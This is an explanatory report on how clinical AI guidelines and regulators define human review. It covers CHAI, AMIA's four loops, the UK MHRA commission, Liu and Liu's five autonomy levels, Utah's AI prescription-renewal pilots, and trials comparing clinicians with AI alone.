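# Human review in clinical AI: what design guidelines specify and how review cycles are built in

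## Clinical AI tools and the bodies that write guidance on them

A clinical AI tool is software that uses machine learning to inform, draft or carry out part of a patient's care. Hospitals and clinics use these tools to flag patients who may be getting worse, read scans, write up consultations and, more recently, prepare orders for drugs and tests. Many count as clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician or patient information or advice about a particular person's care. Coalitions, professional bodies and governments have published a great deal of guidance on clinical AI tools, nearly all of which recommends keeping a qualified person involved. The tools differ a lot in what they let that person do.

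### From output to patient

Risk scores are commonly used for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. The software takes a hospital patient's pulse, temperature and blood results from the electronic record, calculates a probability of sepsis, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the probability passes a threshold. The nurse goes to the bedside, and a doctor then decides whether to order blood cultures and antibiotics. Either can override the alert (reject or change the AI output), so no treatment follows from the score alone.

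If a patient's score stays below the alert threshold, no alert goes off and nobody reviews the output. Whoever chose the threshold made the decision for all such patients in advance. Lowering it catches more cases but produces more false alarms, and staff who get too many alerts start to ignore them. *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023), an early document from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US membership organisation, offers a partial remedy. Outside emergencies, it recommends notifications that do not interrupt staff, so that they can go through them in a batch at a suitable time.

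AI tools that read medical images have a different workflow. The NHS already uses AI to spot strokes and skin cancers, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a press release from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK. When a stroke is suspected, the scanner sends the brain images to the software, which marks what looks like a bleed or a blocked artery and may also move the scan up the radiologist's list. The radiologist reads the images and writes a report, and the stroke team decides on treatment. The radiologist's reading is the review step, the point where a person decides what to do with one AI output. It may matter a good deal whether the radiologist looks at the scan before or after seeing the software's mark. The reordering of the list is easier to overlook.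 It takes effect without anyone approving it and makes another patient's scan wait longer.

Generative tools produce text. An ambient scribe, for example, records a consultation, transcribes it, and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. Other tools draft replies to patients' messages in much the same way. An error in a note can harm the patient later, even though adding the note to the record has no immediate effect. If the draft lists a drug that the patient stopped taking last year, another doctor who was not at the consultation may rely on it when prescribing months later. The clinician who held the consultation is best placed to catch the mistake, but can do so only by reading the draft closely before signing.

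An agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal. To handle a request for a repeat prescription, for example, it looks up the last dose and the latest blood test, checks them against the clinic's rules, and prepares the order. If the order then waits for a doctor's signature, there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must accept, change or reject the output before it takes effect. If the agent instead sends the order to the pharmacy itself, and a doctor or pharmacist monitors orders as they go out or checks them soon afterwards, there is a human on the loop. Each order is then a delegated action, because nobody approved it individually. The software may be identical in both arrangements, and the deployer, meaning the hospital, clinic or health system that puts the tool into use, can switch between them by changing a setting.

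Human review leaves two problems that recur throughout the guidance, automation bias and drift. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, as when a radiologist passes over a visible bleed because the software marked the scan as clear. Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time, caused by changes in patients, data, practice or the model. One of CHAI's examples is laboratory instruments that change over the years. Another is that clinicians may still assume, after an update, that the tool has the old version's strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot easily notice drift. Finding it takes a review cycle, a recurring check of how the tool and its reviewers are performing, by people with the power to change or stop the tool's use.

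### Who writes the guidance

CHAI is the best known of the coalitions and the hardest to classify. Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, helped found it in 2021 while working at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a private charity, paid for the meetings that led to the 2023 blueprint. The steering committee had members from the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford and other health systems, and from Google, Microsoft and the health services company Optum. Six federal bodies sent observers, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the White House science office.

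*Who we are*, a page on CHAI's website, describes the coalition as a public-private partnership, and Orr-Ewing (2025), CHAI's director of strategy and policy, calls it an "industry-led" public-private partnership. That description is fair, since by the coalition's own count 75% of its members are from industry, about a quarter of them startups, alongside 218 health systems. Its funding is also largely private. *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, an investigation by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare, found that founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, had pledged $1.25 million, and that some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee.

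The government always had the smaller role in the public-private partnership, and that role has since mostly ended. When CHAI relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024, two senior officials from the federal health department joined its board as non-voting members: Micky Tripathi, who then ran the department's health IT office, and Troy Tazbaz of the FDA. Both left in July 2024. CHAI's *Predictive AI Newsletter* (2024) said they left to avoid conflicts of interest with the department's own AI work, and told members that staff from both agencies would stay involved in its working groups. In June, Republican members of Congress had written to the FDA, worried that the agency was handing its job to a group in which large technology companies had seats and small firms did not.

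Their main worry was CHAI's most ambitious plan, a national network of "assurance labs" that would test AI tools before hospitals bought them. The Biden administration promoted the idea until its last days in office. Fierce Healthcare reported that the plan collapsed in early 2025, after Anderson heard from hospitals that their real problem was keeping track of tools already in use. One large health system was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

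Federal health officials became openly hostile to CHAI in October 2025. In *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner, Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, then deputy health secretary and FDA commissioner, argued that the previous government had outsourced regulation to companies that stood to profit from it. They wrote that the department would not let CHAI or any other private group operate as "an implicitly government-backed regulator". The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., warned of a "regulatory cartel", according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition.

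The complaint about conflicts of interest has some merit, because CHAI was proposing to organise the testing of its members' products and their competitors'. The claim that CHAI had regulatory power is wrong. It never had authority to approve or block a tool, as O'Neill himself told Politico, and the national network never opened. CHAI has continued without federal backing, and on 1 October 2026 it released a playbook on how hospitals should adopt new AI tools. It is now best described as a private non-profit whose members include some public university health systems.

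The Joint Commission is also private, but hospitals have far more reason to listen to it because many rely on its accreditation to qualify for payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. It is the largest US accreditor, and inspects hospitals against a set of standards. The Joint Commission (2025) says it reaches more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with CHAI to produce guidance, playbooks and, later, a certification programme. They did not announce any new condition of accreditation.

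Professional societies write statements that set out what a profession expects of its members. The American Medical Association (AMA) represents doctors in the United States, and the World Medical Association brings together national doctors' associations from many countries. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) is the society for people who work on health data and software. It sorts human involvement into four "loops". Licensing boards and courts may take these societies' statements into account but don't have to.

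The authority of a research consortium's guideline rests on how it was made. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is a guideline for trustworthy healthcare AI from 117 experts in 50 countries. Researchers from five European medical imaging projects first drafted 55 recommendations, and a panel of 72 voted on each one in an online survey. The organisers kept for discussion those with more than 90% agreement, dropped others that had been heavily criticised, and merged some of the rest, which left 22. Later rounds brought the total to 30, and another 44 people from outside the project, including patient advocates and regulatory experts, commented on the result. This process is a careful way to find out what a group of experts can agree on, but it does not test whether patients do better in hospitals that follow the recommendations. It may also favour general wording, because the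 recommendations most criticised in the survey were mainly those that named specific methods.

### What force the documents have

Most of the documents so far are voluntary guidance. A hospital can ignore a CHAI playbook or the FUTURE-AI guideline without penalty, but if it writes the text into its policies or supplier contracts, staff and suppliers must follow it.

In certification, an outside organisation compares a product, company or hospital with a published standard and awards a certificate if it passes. The pressure to get certified comes from customers who insist on it. URAC, a healthcare accreditor, and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, both announced AI certification programmes in the second half of 2025, so buyers now have to judge the certifiers too. These programmes can be unstable. Signal1, a company that helps hospitals manage their AI tools, signed a certification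 agreement with CHAI in October 2025. A company representative told Fierce Healthcare that by February 2026 CHAI was rebranding the programme and had asked its partners to immediately stop calling themselves certified.

Public authorities such as the FDA and the MHRA issue regulatory guidance to explain how they interpret the law and what evidence they expect. A company can usually try to meet the law in some other way, but few would choose to, since the authority that wrote the guidance will also judge the product.

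The European Union's Medical Device Regulation and AI Act are legally binding. But medical device law covers software only if it counts as a medical device, and people disagree about whether some tools do. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, a page on the commission it set up in 2025, singles out ambient voice technology, which includes scribes, as an area where the health system and industry urgently need clarity.

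### The UK National Commission

The MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare on 26 September 2025 to advise it on a new regulatory framework, because the existing one was developed for devices that stay the same after approval. The commission had no statutory powers. Alastair Denniston, a practising eye doctor and professor of regulatory science, chaired it, with Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, as deputy.

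The MHRA describes the commission as independent. Its members came from outside the agency, but the MHRA created the commission and supplied its secretariat, and the agency's chief executive chaired one of its four working groups. The health technology news site HTN reports in *National commission launched to tackle regulatory challenges* (2025) that technology suppliers, including Google and Microsoft, also took part. Another member was Brian Anderson, the head of CHAI, the coalition that the US government disowned in October 2025. The commission was still a government advisory body that took advice from industry, and it differs from a public-private partnership in who set it up and whom it answered to.

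A call for evidence ran from December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses. In its summary, the MHRA (2026) reported strong agreement that AI should add to the work of professionals and not take full responsibility for clinical decisions. Patients expected a clinician to check decisions that involved AI. Professionals warned of over-reliance, and companies supported human-in-the-loop safeguards. Respondents disagreed over who should be liable, with some naming the clinician who uses the tool, others the hospital and others the manufacturer. Among patients and the public, 34% wanted "significant reform" and 35% a complete overhaul, whereas most respondents in the other main groups chose significant reform.

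People who answer a call for evidence are self-selected, so these percentages describe only the respondents. The commission also used nationally representative polling by Ipsos and workshops that the Health Foundation, a charity, ran with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. The workshop participants considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI and put accuracy first among their priorities. MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) reports that sector roundtables brought in more than 30 organisations and 117 clinicians and representatives. Across all its activities, the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people.

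The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It wanted regulators to monitor AI devices throughout their working life instead of relying on a single approval. It also proposed staged authorisation, in which regulators first allow a tool to be used under close supervision, then loosen the limits as evidence builds up. Other recommendations were to give the MHRA stronger enforcement powers and the public a way to look up safety information about a particular device.

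Ministers replied in less than four weeks. In MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), a policy paper dated 6 October, the government accepts all 44 recommendations and gives initial next steps for each. Acceptance did not change the law, and some commitments are firmer than others. According to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how to manage changes to AI devices after approval. It also promised a consultation in 2027 on which AI products count as medical devices and in which risk class. The government committed only to exploring new pathways for staged authorisation. A full timetable, with a responsible body for each recommendation, is due by spring 2027.

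## What "human in the loop" means

Companies that answered the MHRA's call for evidence supported human-in-the-loop safeguards, but they may not all have meant the same thing by the phrase. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 134 studies from medicine and other fields and complained of a lack of standard terminology. In machine learning, the phrase often covers people who label training data or rate a model's answers while it is still learning. A company could therefore call its drafting tool "human-in-the-loop" because doctors rated thousands of drafts during training, even if no doctor reads the messages it now sends to patients.

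### One question to ask of every case

The main distinction in patient care is whether a person must authorise each case before the system's output takes effect. If so, the human is in the loop. If not, the human is on the loop when somebody watches what the system does or checks it soon afterwards, and out of the loop when nobody does.

AMIA's one-page figure, *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, makes the same distinctions. Lazaros and colleagues define "human on the loop" more loosely, describing the monitoring as optional. By that definition, a hospital could claim to have a human on the loop while nobody is monitoring the system. It seems safer to say that the human is out of the loop whenever nobody is monitoring.

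The word "must" matters too, because a doctor who happens to glance at an order before it goes to the pharmacy is not in the loop if the order would have gone anyway. If the reviewer goes home early, the order waits until morning in a system with a human in the loop but still goes out in one with a human on the loop.

Many outputs have more than one effect, which can make it harder to say when an output "takes effect". If stroke software also reorders the list of scans, the radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis but not for the order of the queue. A hospital therefore needs to ask, for each effect, whether a human is in the loop, because asking once per product will miss some effects.

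### AMIA's four loops

AMIA wants "human in the loop" to mean much more than approving single cases. Its *Proposed Policy Positions*, a 2026 document on AI in clinical decision support, defines human oversight as a process in which a qualified person or a defined group oversees AI systems, citing Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. AMIA calls human-in-the-loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and divides it into four loops. In footnotes, it credits a 2026 editorial in the journal NEJM AI for that criticism, for two of the loops (governance and learning), and for the underlying argument that a human in the loop protects patients only if the right people have power at the right points in the system.

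In the design loop, clinicians and patients help design the tool, try it out and give feedback, and they keep doing so as developers refine it. For a sepsis alert, nurses might decide at this stage what the alert shows and how it interrupts them.

Most people think of "human in the loop" as the clinical loop, which takes place at the point of care each time someone uses the tool. It includes whoever makes the request and whoever receives and interprets the output. The clinician decides whether to accept, modify or override the output. AMIA also counts the way the software presents the output as part of this loop.

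In the governance loop, people decide which tools to deploy and where, what evidence to ask for before deployment, and which trade-offs to accept. AMIA's definition lists "who approves it" as a question to settle, but AMIA later gives authority over AI use to institutional governance bodies, which in a hospital would usually mean a committee. The committee that buys a sepsis tool would also naturally be the one to set its alert threshold.

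The learning loop starts after deployment. Somebody monitors performance, checks for drift, audits accuracy and fairness across patient groups, manages updates, and takes responsibility when the model changes. AMIA again doesn't specify who does this. It could be the hospital's informatics team or the developer, and the two may have different reasons to report a problem.

The four loops are a useful list of places where people need some power over a tool. A nurse at the bedside can't see the patients whose scores never reached the threshold, or change the threshold. But under this wider definition, a patient who hears "we have humans in the loop" can't know whether anyone checked their case. AMIA takes the wider definition quite far. It describes the Medicare App Library, a federal list of health apps, as a promising model of "meaningful human oversight" because outside organisations review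 each app's privacy, security, clinical evidence and usability before Medicare accepts it. That may well be a good way to screen apps, but nobody in the process sees the advice an app gives to a particular person. It would be clearer to keep "in the loop" for people authorising individual cases and to call the rest design, governance and monitoring.

### AMIA's conditions for proper oversight

AMIA argues that "a clinician reviews the output" is a weak safeguard by itself, because clinicians train in medicine and not in computing, and may not understand the algorithm they are supposed to overrule. It therefore sets five minimum conditions:

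- Developers disclose the source, scope and characteristics of the training data, and the design of the model.
- Users get a clear account of the tool's intended use, limitations and risks.
- Tools follow agreed standards similar to drug labels, with indications and contraindications.
- Someone validates the tool clinically, monitors it after deployment, and updates it with what the monitoring turns up.
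- The system provides explanations and documentation, and people review them. A second AI cannot be the only reviewer.

These conditions mostly concern what the reviewer can find out and whether the tool works, and they leave out the reviewer's working conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande and two colleagues, who ask for knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. AMIA covers knowledge thoroughly, and elsewhere covers authority by asking for an "empowered" person with the relevant expertise. It has no condition about time, so a doctor with excellent documentation and a few seconds per order would satisfy its list.

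AMIA also wants more human oversight where a mistake could do more damage. This principle is sensible, but it can conflict with a second rule in the same proposal. Under that rule, the degree of supervision determines how risky a tool is, so fully autonomous systems should face the most regulatory scrutiny, while tools that work through a clinician generally count as lower risk. A sepsis score that misses a patient can contribute to a death, so it needs close oversight under the first rule, but it belongs in the lower-risk group under the second because a clinician decides how to act on the score. An agent that sends appointment reminders by itself is unlikely to cause serious harm, so it needs little oversight under the first rule, but it should face the most scrutiny under the second because it is fully autonomous.

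AMIA also does not say how much oversight each level of harm requires. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* identifies this as a general gap, noting that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should scale with autonomy or what level of review remains meaningful. A hospital that adopted AMIA's rule would still have to write its own scale for matching oversight to harm.

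### What AMIA asks of government

AMIA considers it inadequate to rely only on industry or only on clinicians, and wants consistent, enforceable federal law. It worries that a hospital group working in several states could break one state's rules by following another's. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting healthcare in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July.

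AMIA asks for special attention to adaptive systems, which keep learning from the cases they process. Their performance can drift after approval, and two similar patients may get different advice a month apart. AMIA also wants apps that give diagnoses or treatment suggestions directly to patients to show users whether the developer submitted them to the FDA and what risk class they are in.

The last part of the proposal is a federal public-private partnership to vet and recommend policy on healthcare AI. Its members would include industry, professional societies, health systems, universities, patients, and four agencies of the federal health department: the health IT office, the Medicare and Medicaid agency, and the agencies responsible for healthcare research and for services in underserved areas. The list omits the FDA, which is odd because the FDA regulates medical devices. AMIA also wants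 policymakers to set up a trial through Medicare's innovation centre to study how people and AI work together in patient care. The trial would cover, among other things, privacy, documentation burden, and how to check AI output for invented facts. AMIA hopes the results would help settle who is accountable, who is liable and who pays.

Unlike CHAI, the partnership would be created by the government and would advise on policy instead of organising product testing. That might address some of the complaints officials made about CHAI in 2025, but it is doubtful that the same officials would want another body with industry members.

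AMIA does not appear to have adopted the text as of early December 2026, and the document still has "proposed" in its title. *Human Judgement in the Age of Clinical AI*, AMIA's page for a one-day policy forum in Washington with federal agencies and congressional staff, says attendees will gain a clear understanding of AMIA's position. But one question on the agenda is where a reliable AI "copilot" ends and full decision-making authority begins, and the four loops do not define that boundary.

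### Five levels of autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, address that question directly. Their scale, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November 2026, has five levels. A hypothetical patient with high blood pressure helps to tell them apart:

- **A0, informational support.** The software shows the doctor the patient's recent readings.
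- **A1, advisory decision support.** It suggests a higher dose, and the doctor writes the order.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution.** It prepares the order for the higher dose, which goes nowhere until the doctor approves it.
- **A3, bounded delegated action.** It sends the order itself, within limits that people set beforehand.
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management.** It runs the patient's treatment over months and changes its approach as the patient responds.

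The action-enablement boundary, one of the two that matter most, lies between A1 and A2, where the software starts to prepare something that a computer can execute. From A2 on, Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation of the specific case before release. The doctor makes the decision on both sides of the boundary, but at A2 can approve a prepared order with a click. At A1 the doctor has to write the order, and may notice while writing it that the dose is wrong.

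The delegation boundary, which lies between A2 and A3, also separates a human in the loop from a human on the loop. Beyond it, the system can act without "contemporaneous, case-specific authorization". The word "contemporaneous" excludes permission that a doctor gave in advance for a whole category of patients. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has a similar boundary at Level 3 of its own scale, where the system moves from advice to delegated execution. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review article, also treats drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency.

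The level depends only on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the software influences the decision, how far ahead in time its actions reach, and whether its scope can change, but these don't affect the level. This keeps the scale simple but makes the level a poor measure of danger. If doctors follow a tool's advice almost every time, the tool is still at A1, however much harm its errors do.

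Liu and Liu assign the level to a task and an action within a particular workflow, because one product can operate at several levels. The repeat-prescription agent is at A0 when it looks up the last blood test and at A2 when it prepares the order. If the clinic then stops requiring the doctor's signature, the last step moves to A3, and a label on the product would become out of date. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots in clinical care, similarly warns that a single autonomy label can hide important differences in human oversight. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends setting approval thresholds for each task based on the consequences of an error.

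The drawback is paperwork, since a hospital whose agent performs thirty tasks needs at least thirty classifications and has to review them whenever someone changes the workflow. Liu and Liu accept that independent researchers still need to test how much work this takes and whether different people would assign the same level. They say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task, and they do not present the higher levels as a goal for hospitals.

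### Four cases, and one that is harder to place

The table below shows how the two schemes fit together in four common uses of AI. The levels follow Liu and Liu's definitions, and the last column gives the part of AMIA's scheme that matters most for safety in each case.

| Case | Must a person authorise it first? | Human's position | Level | Most important AMIA loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Yes for treatment, no for the alert | In the loop for treatment | A0 or A1 | Governance, through the threshold |
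| Drafted reply to a patient | Yes, if a clinician has to press send | In the loop | A2 | Clinical |
| Order prepared for signature | Yes | In the loop | A2 | Clinical |
| Automatic prescription renewal | No | On or out of the loop | A3 | Governance and learning |

The sepsis alert is at A0 if it shows only a probability and at A1 if it recommends blood cultures and antibiotics. If it also opens a form with those orders filled in, that step is at A2. None of these levels covers a patient whose score stays below the threshold. The software gives no advice and takes no action, so nobody has anything to authorise, but the lack of an alert may delay treatment. AMIA's scheme handles this case better because its governance loop includes the trade-offs a hospital accepts when it deploys a tool.

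The drafted reply does not always fit A2. A1 seems a better fit if the clinician only takes a few phrases from the draft while writing a message. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter written for leaders of academic medical centres, notes that some inbox tools can also be set up to send replies automatically, which moves the same task to A3. A clinician who presses send without reading the draft is still in the loop by the simple question, because the message could not have gone out otherwise. But Liu and Liu require informed authorisation, which this clinician did not give. For that message, the workflow has the form of A2 but offers little more protection than A3.

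An order prepared for signature is the clearest example of A2, as long as the doctor looks at each order. If the software lets the doctor select forty renewals and sign them all with one click, the doctor has authorised every order, but it's hard to say they made a decision about each case. A draft law in Utah addresses this more directly than either scheme. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft of 24 November defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. A review does not count if the clinician is overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case. It also does not count if the clinician checks only a sample, checks after the output has reached the patient, or confirms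 only that the system ran or that a form is complete.

The harder case is an order that goes out unless someone objects. For example, the software might prepare a renewal at nine o'clock, put it on a doctor's screen, and send it at noon if the doctor has not stopped it. Nobody has to authorise the order, so the human is on the loop at best and the order is at A3. A supplier might well still call this human-in-the-loop, since the doctor can see every order beforehand and stop any of them. On some days the doctor will read them all, but an order the doctor read and approved of leaves the same record as one the doctor never opened.

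AMIA's figure supports the same answer, because it describes a human on the loop as someone who supervises while the AI acts independently. The figure's four loops do not settle the matter, since a doctor who lets an order through could count as having accepted it. The remaining item on the Utah draft's list of what is not meaningful review is an arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it. That seems right, because if the doctor is called away to an emergency at half past nine, every order on the screen still goes to the pharmacy at noon.

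Utah is also where automatic renewal is closest to ordinary practice. The state has agreements with several companies, including Doctronic, to test AI that renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two phases. In the first, a licensed physician reviews each renewal before it reaches a pharmacist, which is A2 with a human in the loop. In the second, the AI may send the renewal directly to the pharmacist. Tanner reported that Doctronic was still in the first phase in early November 2026.

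The second phase would be at A3, not A4, because the agreements limit the AI to listed drugs and leave any change of dose or frequency to a physician. Whether the human is on the loop or out of it depends on how one counts the pharmacist, who handles the prescription before the patient gets the drug and can refer it to a physician at the company. The pharmacist has a real chance to stop a bad renewal. But the Utah office says it designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible, so pharmacists will presumably do their usual checks and not repeat the AI's assessment of whether the patient should stay on the drug.

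The office also says that a licensed physician signs and approves every renewal, "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. In the first phase, a doctor looks at each patient's request. In the second, the doctor may have only approved a set of rules months earlier and may not know the patient exists. The prescription carries the doctor's name in both phases.

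## The principle that AI should support clinicians, not replace them

Whether the second phase of Utah's pilots still counts as AI supporting clinicians depends on what people mean by the principle. It runs together four claims:

- A clinician makes the final decision.
- A clinician bears responsibility for the result.
- A clinician working with AI decides better than AI alone.
- Patients have a right to human contact.

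A hospital can honour some of these claims and not others. The second phase in Utah keeps a responsible doctor but removes the doctor's decision about the individual patient. A clinic could let software diagnose patients by itself and have a nurse explain the diagnosis, which would preserve human contact but nothing else on the list. Trials can disprove the claim about better decisions, but not the other claims.

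### The final decision

The argument for giving clinicians the last word is that the right treatment often depends on information the software doesn't have, including what the patient wants and facts that never reach the record, such as whether the patient lives alone. A clinician can find these things out by asking, and is usually the only person who has both this information and the AI's output and so can combine them. Unpaid carers in workshops for the UK National Commission made a similar point, saying that AI would miss emotional context.

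This argument fits some decisions much better than others. Whether a photograph of the retina shows bleeding doesn't depend on the patient's wishes, and the clinician may know nothing relevant that the software lacks. If the clinician is also less accurate than the software, giving the clinician the final decision means more patients get a wrong answer.

A defender of this principle can reply that nobody knows in advance which cases will be unusual, so a person should always be able to step in. That seems right, but a doctor could still step in if the software acted by default. Justifying a rule that a clinician must approve every case would also require showing that the approvals prevent more errors than they introduce.

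### Responsibility

When care goes wrong, the patient needs somebody who can explain what happened, answer for it and, in a serious case, lose a licence. Software can do none of this, so it seems natural to leave responsibility with the treating clinician, who already bears it for decisions made without AI.

This reasoning rules out only the software as the party responsible for harm. The company that built the tool and the hospital that bought it can also be held responsible. Holding people responsible for things they could not control is also unfair, and a doctor with a few seconds per draft and no way to examine the model controls very little. Technology companies told the UK National Commission that they worried about clinicians becoming "liability sinks", who take the blame for errors caused by the system's design.

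One could reply that when several organisations share responsibility, each can blame the others, whereas a named clinician gives the patient one person to approach first. A clinician who expects to be held responsible for a note may also read it more carefully. Both points have some force, but making a doctor responsible doesn't give them the time that careful reading takes.

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) states that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment "must always lie with the physician", but also that accountability should be shared in proportion to each party's role and not default to one of them. These positions are compatible if the first concerns professional duty and the second legal liability, though the association does not draw that distinction.

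### Clinicians with AI against AI alone

Clinicians working with an AI are usually expected to outperform the AI alone because the two make different mistakes and the clinician can generally tell which is right when they disagree. Recent trials support the first assumption but provide much less support for the second.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, were given difficult kidney cases. Participants in the AI group first answered alone, then saw a fixed suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could revise their answer. The group without AI listed the correct diagnosis in the top three in 37.2% of answers, and the group with AI did so in 57.5%. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

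The revisions explain most of the gap between the assisted clinicians and GPT-5. Participants corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they first got wrong and GPT-5 got right. Only 1 of 69 correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, so clinicians in this trial lost far more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested whole management plans instead of diagnoses. The cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any tools they liked. An automated grader scored the plans against lists of actions that specialists had rated as appropriate or harmful.

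The physicians wrote better plans with AI, but their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Those who used the model averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case and left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and the model's recommendations, because the physicians knew things the model had missed.

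The scoring may exaggerate the AI's lead. Wu and colleagues found that the grader often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. That probably lowers the score of a doctor who writes a short plan more than that of a model that writes a long one. But it can't explain the kidney trial's result, because participants in that trial only had to name a diagnosis.

Earlier trials had suggested the same. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with a language model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025)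 got better results by designing the collaboration more carefully. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, clinicians in that trial scored 85% and 82% with two ways of working with AI, compared with 75% with conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone.

The pattern extends beyond language models. In a keynote reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI model outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet showing them its results did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight.

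*HeartAgent* (2026) tested an AI system for diagnosing heart disease on 100 hospital notes, against two cardiologists who answered jointly. Here, unlike in the other comparisons, the cardiologists beat the AI, and they did even better with its help. The system ran on Llama-3.3-70B, a fairly modest open model. Specialists may gain most from an AI that is roughly as good as they are, though two cardiologists are too few to tell us much.

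| Study | Measure | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 16 points above clinicians alone |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnostic accuracy | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| *HeartAgent* | Top-three diagnostic accuracy | 65.0% | about 77% | 59.7% |

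"AI alone" is a slightly misleading name for the last column, because in each of these studies a person had already written up the findings, either from examining a real patient or for an invented case. The AI never had to notice that a patient was short of breath or get a reluctant one to talk about drinking. Bentegeac and colleagues make this point about their own cases, which present tidy information around a single diagnosis. They also cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models beat human comparators in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

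*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is closer to practice because physicians held the consultations. After statistical adjustment, they diagnosed correctly 74.6% of the time with AI and 62.3% without it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the comparison that matters is between physicians with AI and physicians alone, not between AI and physicians. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, likewise warns that a model's accuracy does not show that clinicians reason better when they use it.

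Comparing doctors who use an AI tool with doctors who don't is the right test for a hospital deciding whether to provide the tool. But it can't support the claim that a clinician must stay involved, because it never measures how the AI performs alone. Supporting that claim would require comparing doctors who use AI with the AI alone, and on written cases the strongest models have mostly done better alone than doctors using them.

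Supporters of the claim can still point to the combined plans in Wu and colleagues' study as evidence that better teamwork would reverse the result. Training may help. Bentegeac and colleagues mention a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which physicians who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a model, against 42.6% without one. Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another's work, and the benefit depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. The same may well be true of people, because a final reviewer weaker than the system under review can remove good advice along with the bad.

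### Human contact

People who are ill usually want someone to listen to them, and a good conversation can bring out facts that change the diagnosis. If software can't offer the same kind of attention, replacing the clinician takes away something valuable even when the software's answer is correct. In a statement to the 2026 World Health Assembly, the World Medical Association joined other professions, together representing 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists, in calling for AI to support the patient's relationship with health professionals, not replace it. ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* reports that the American College of Physicians takes a similar view.

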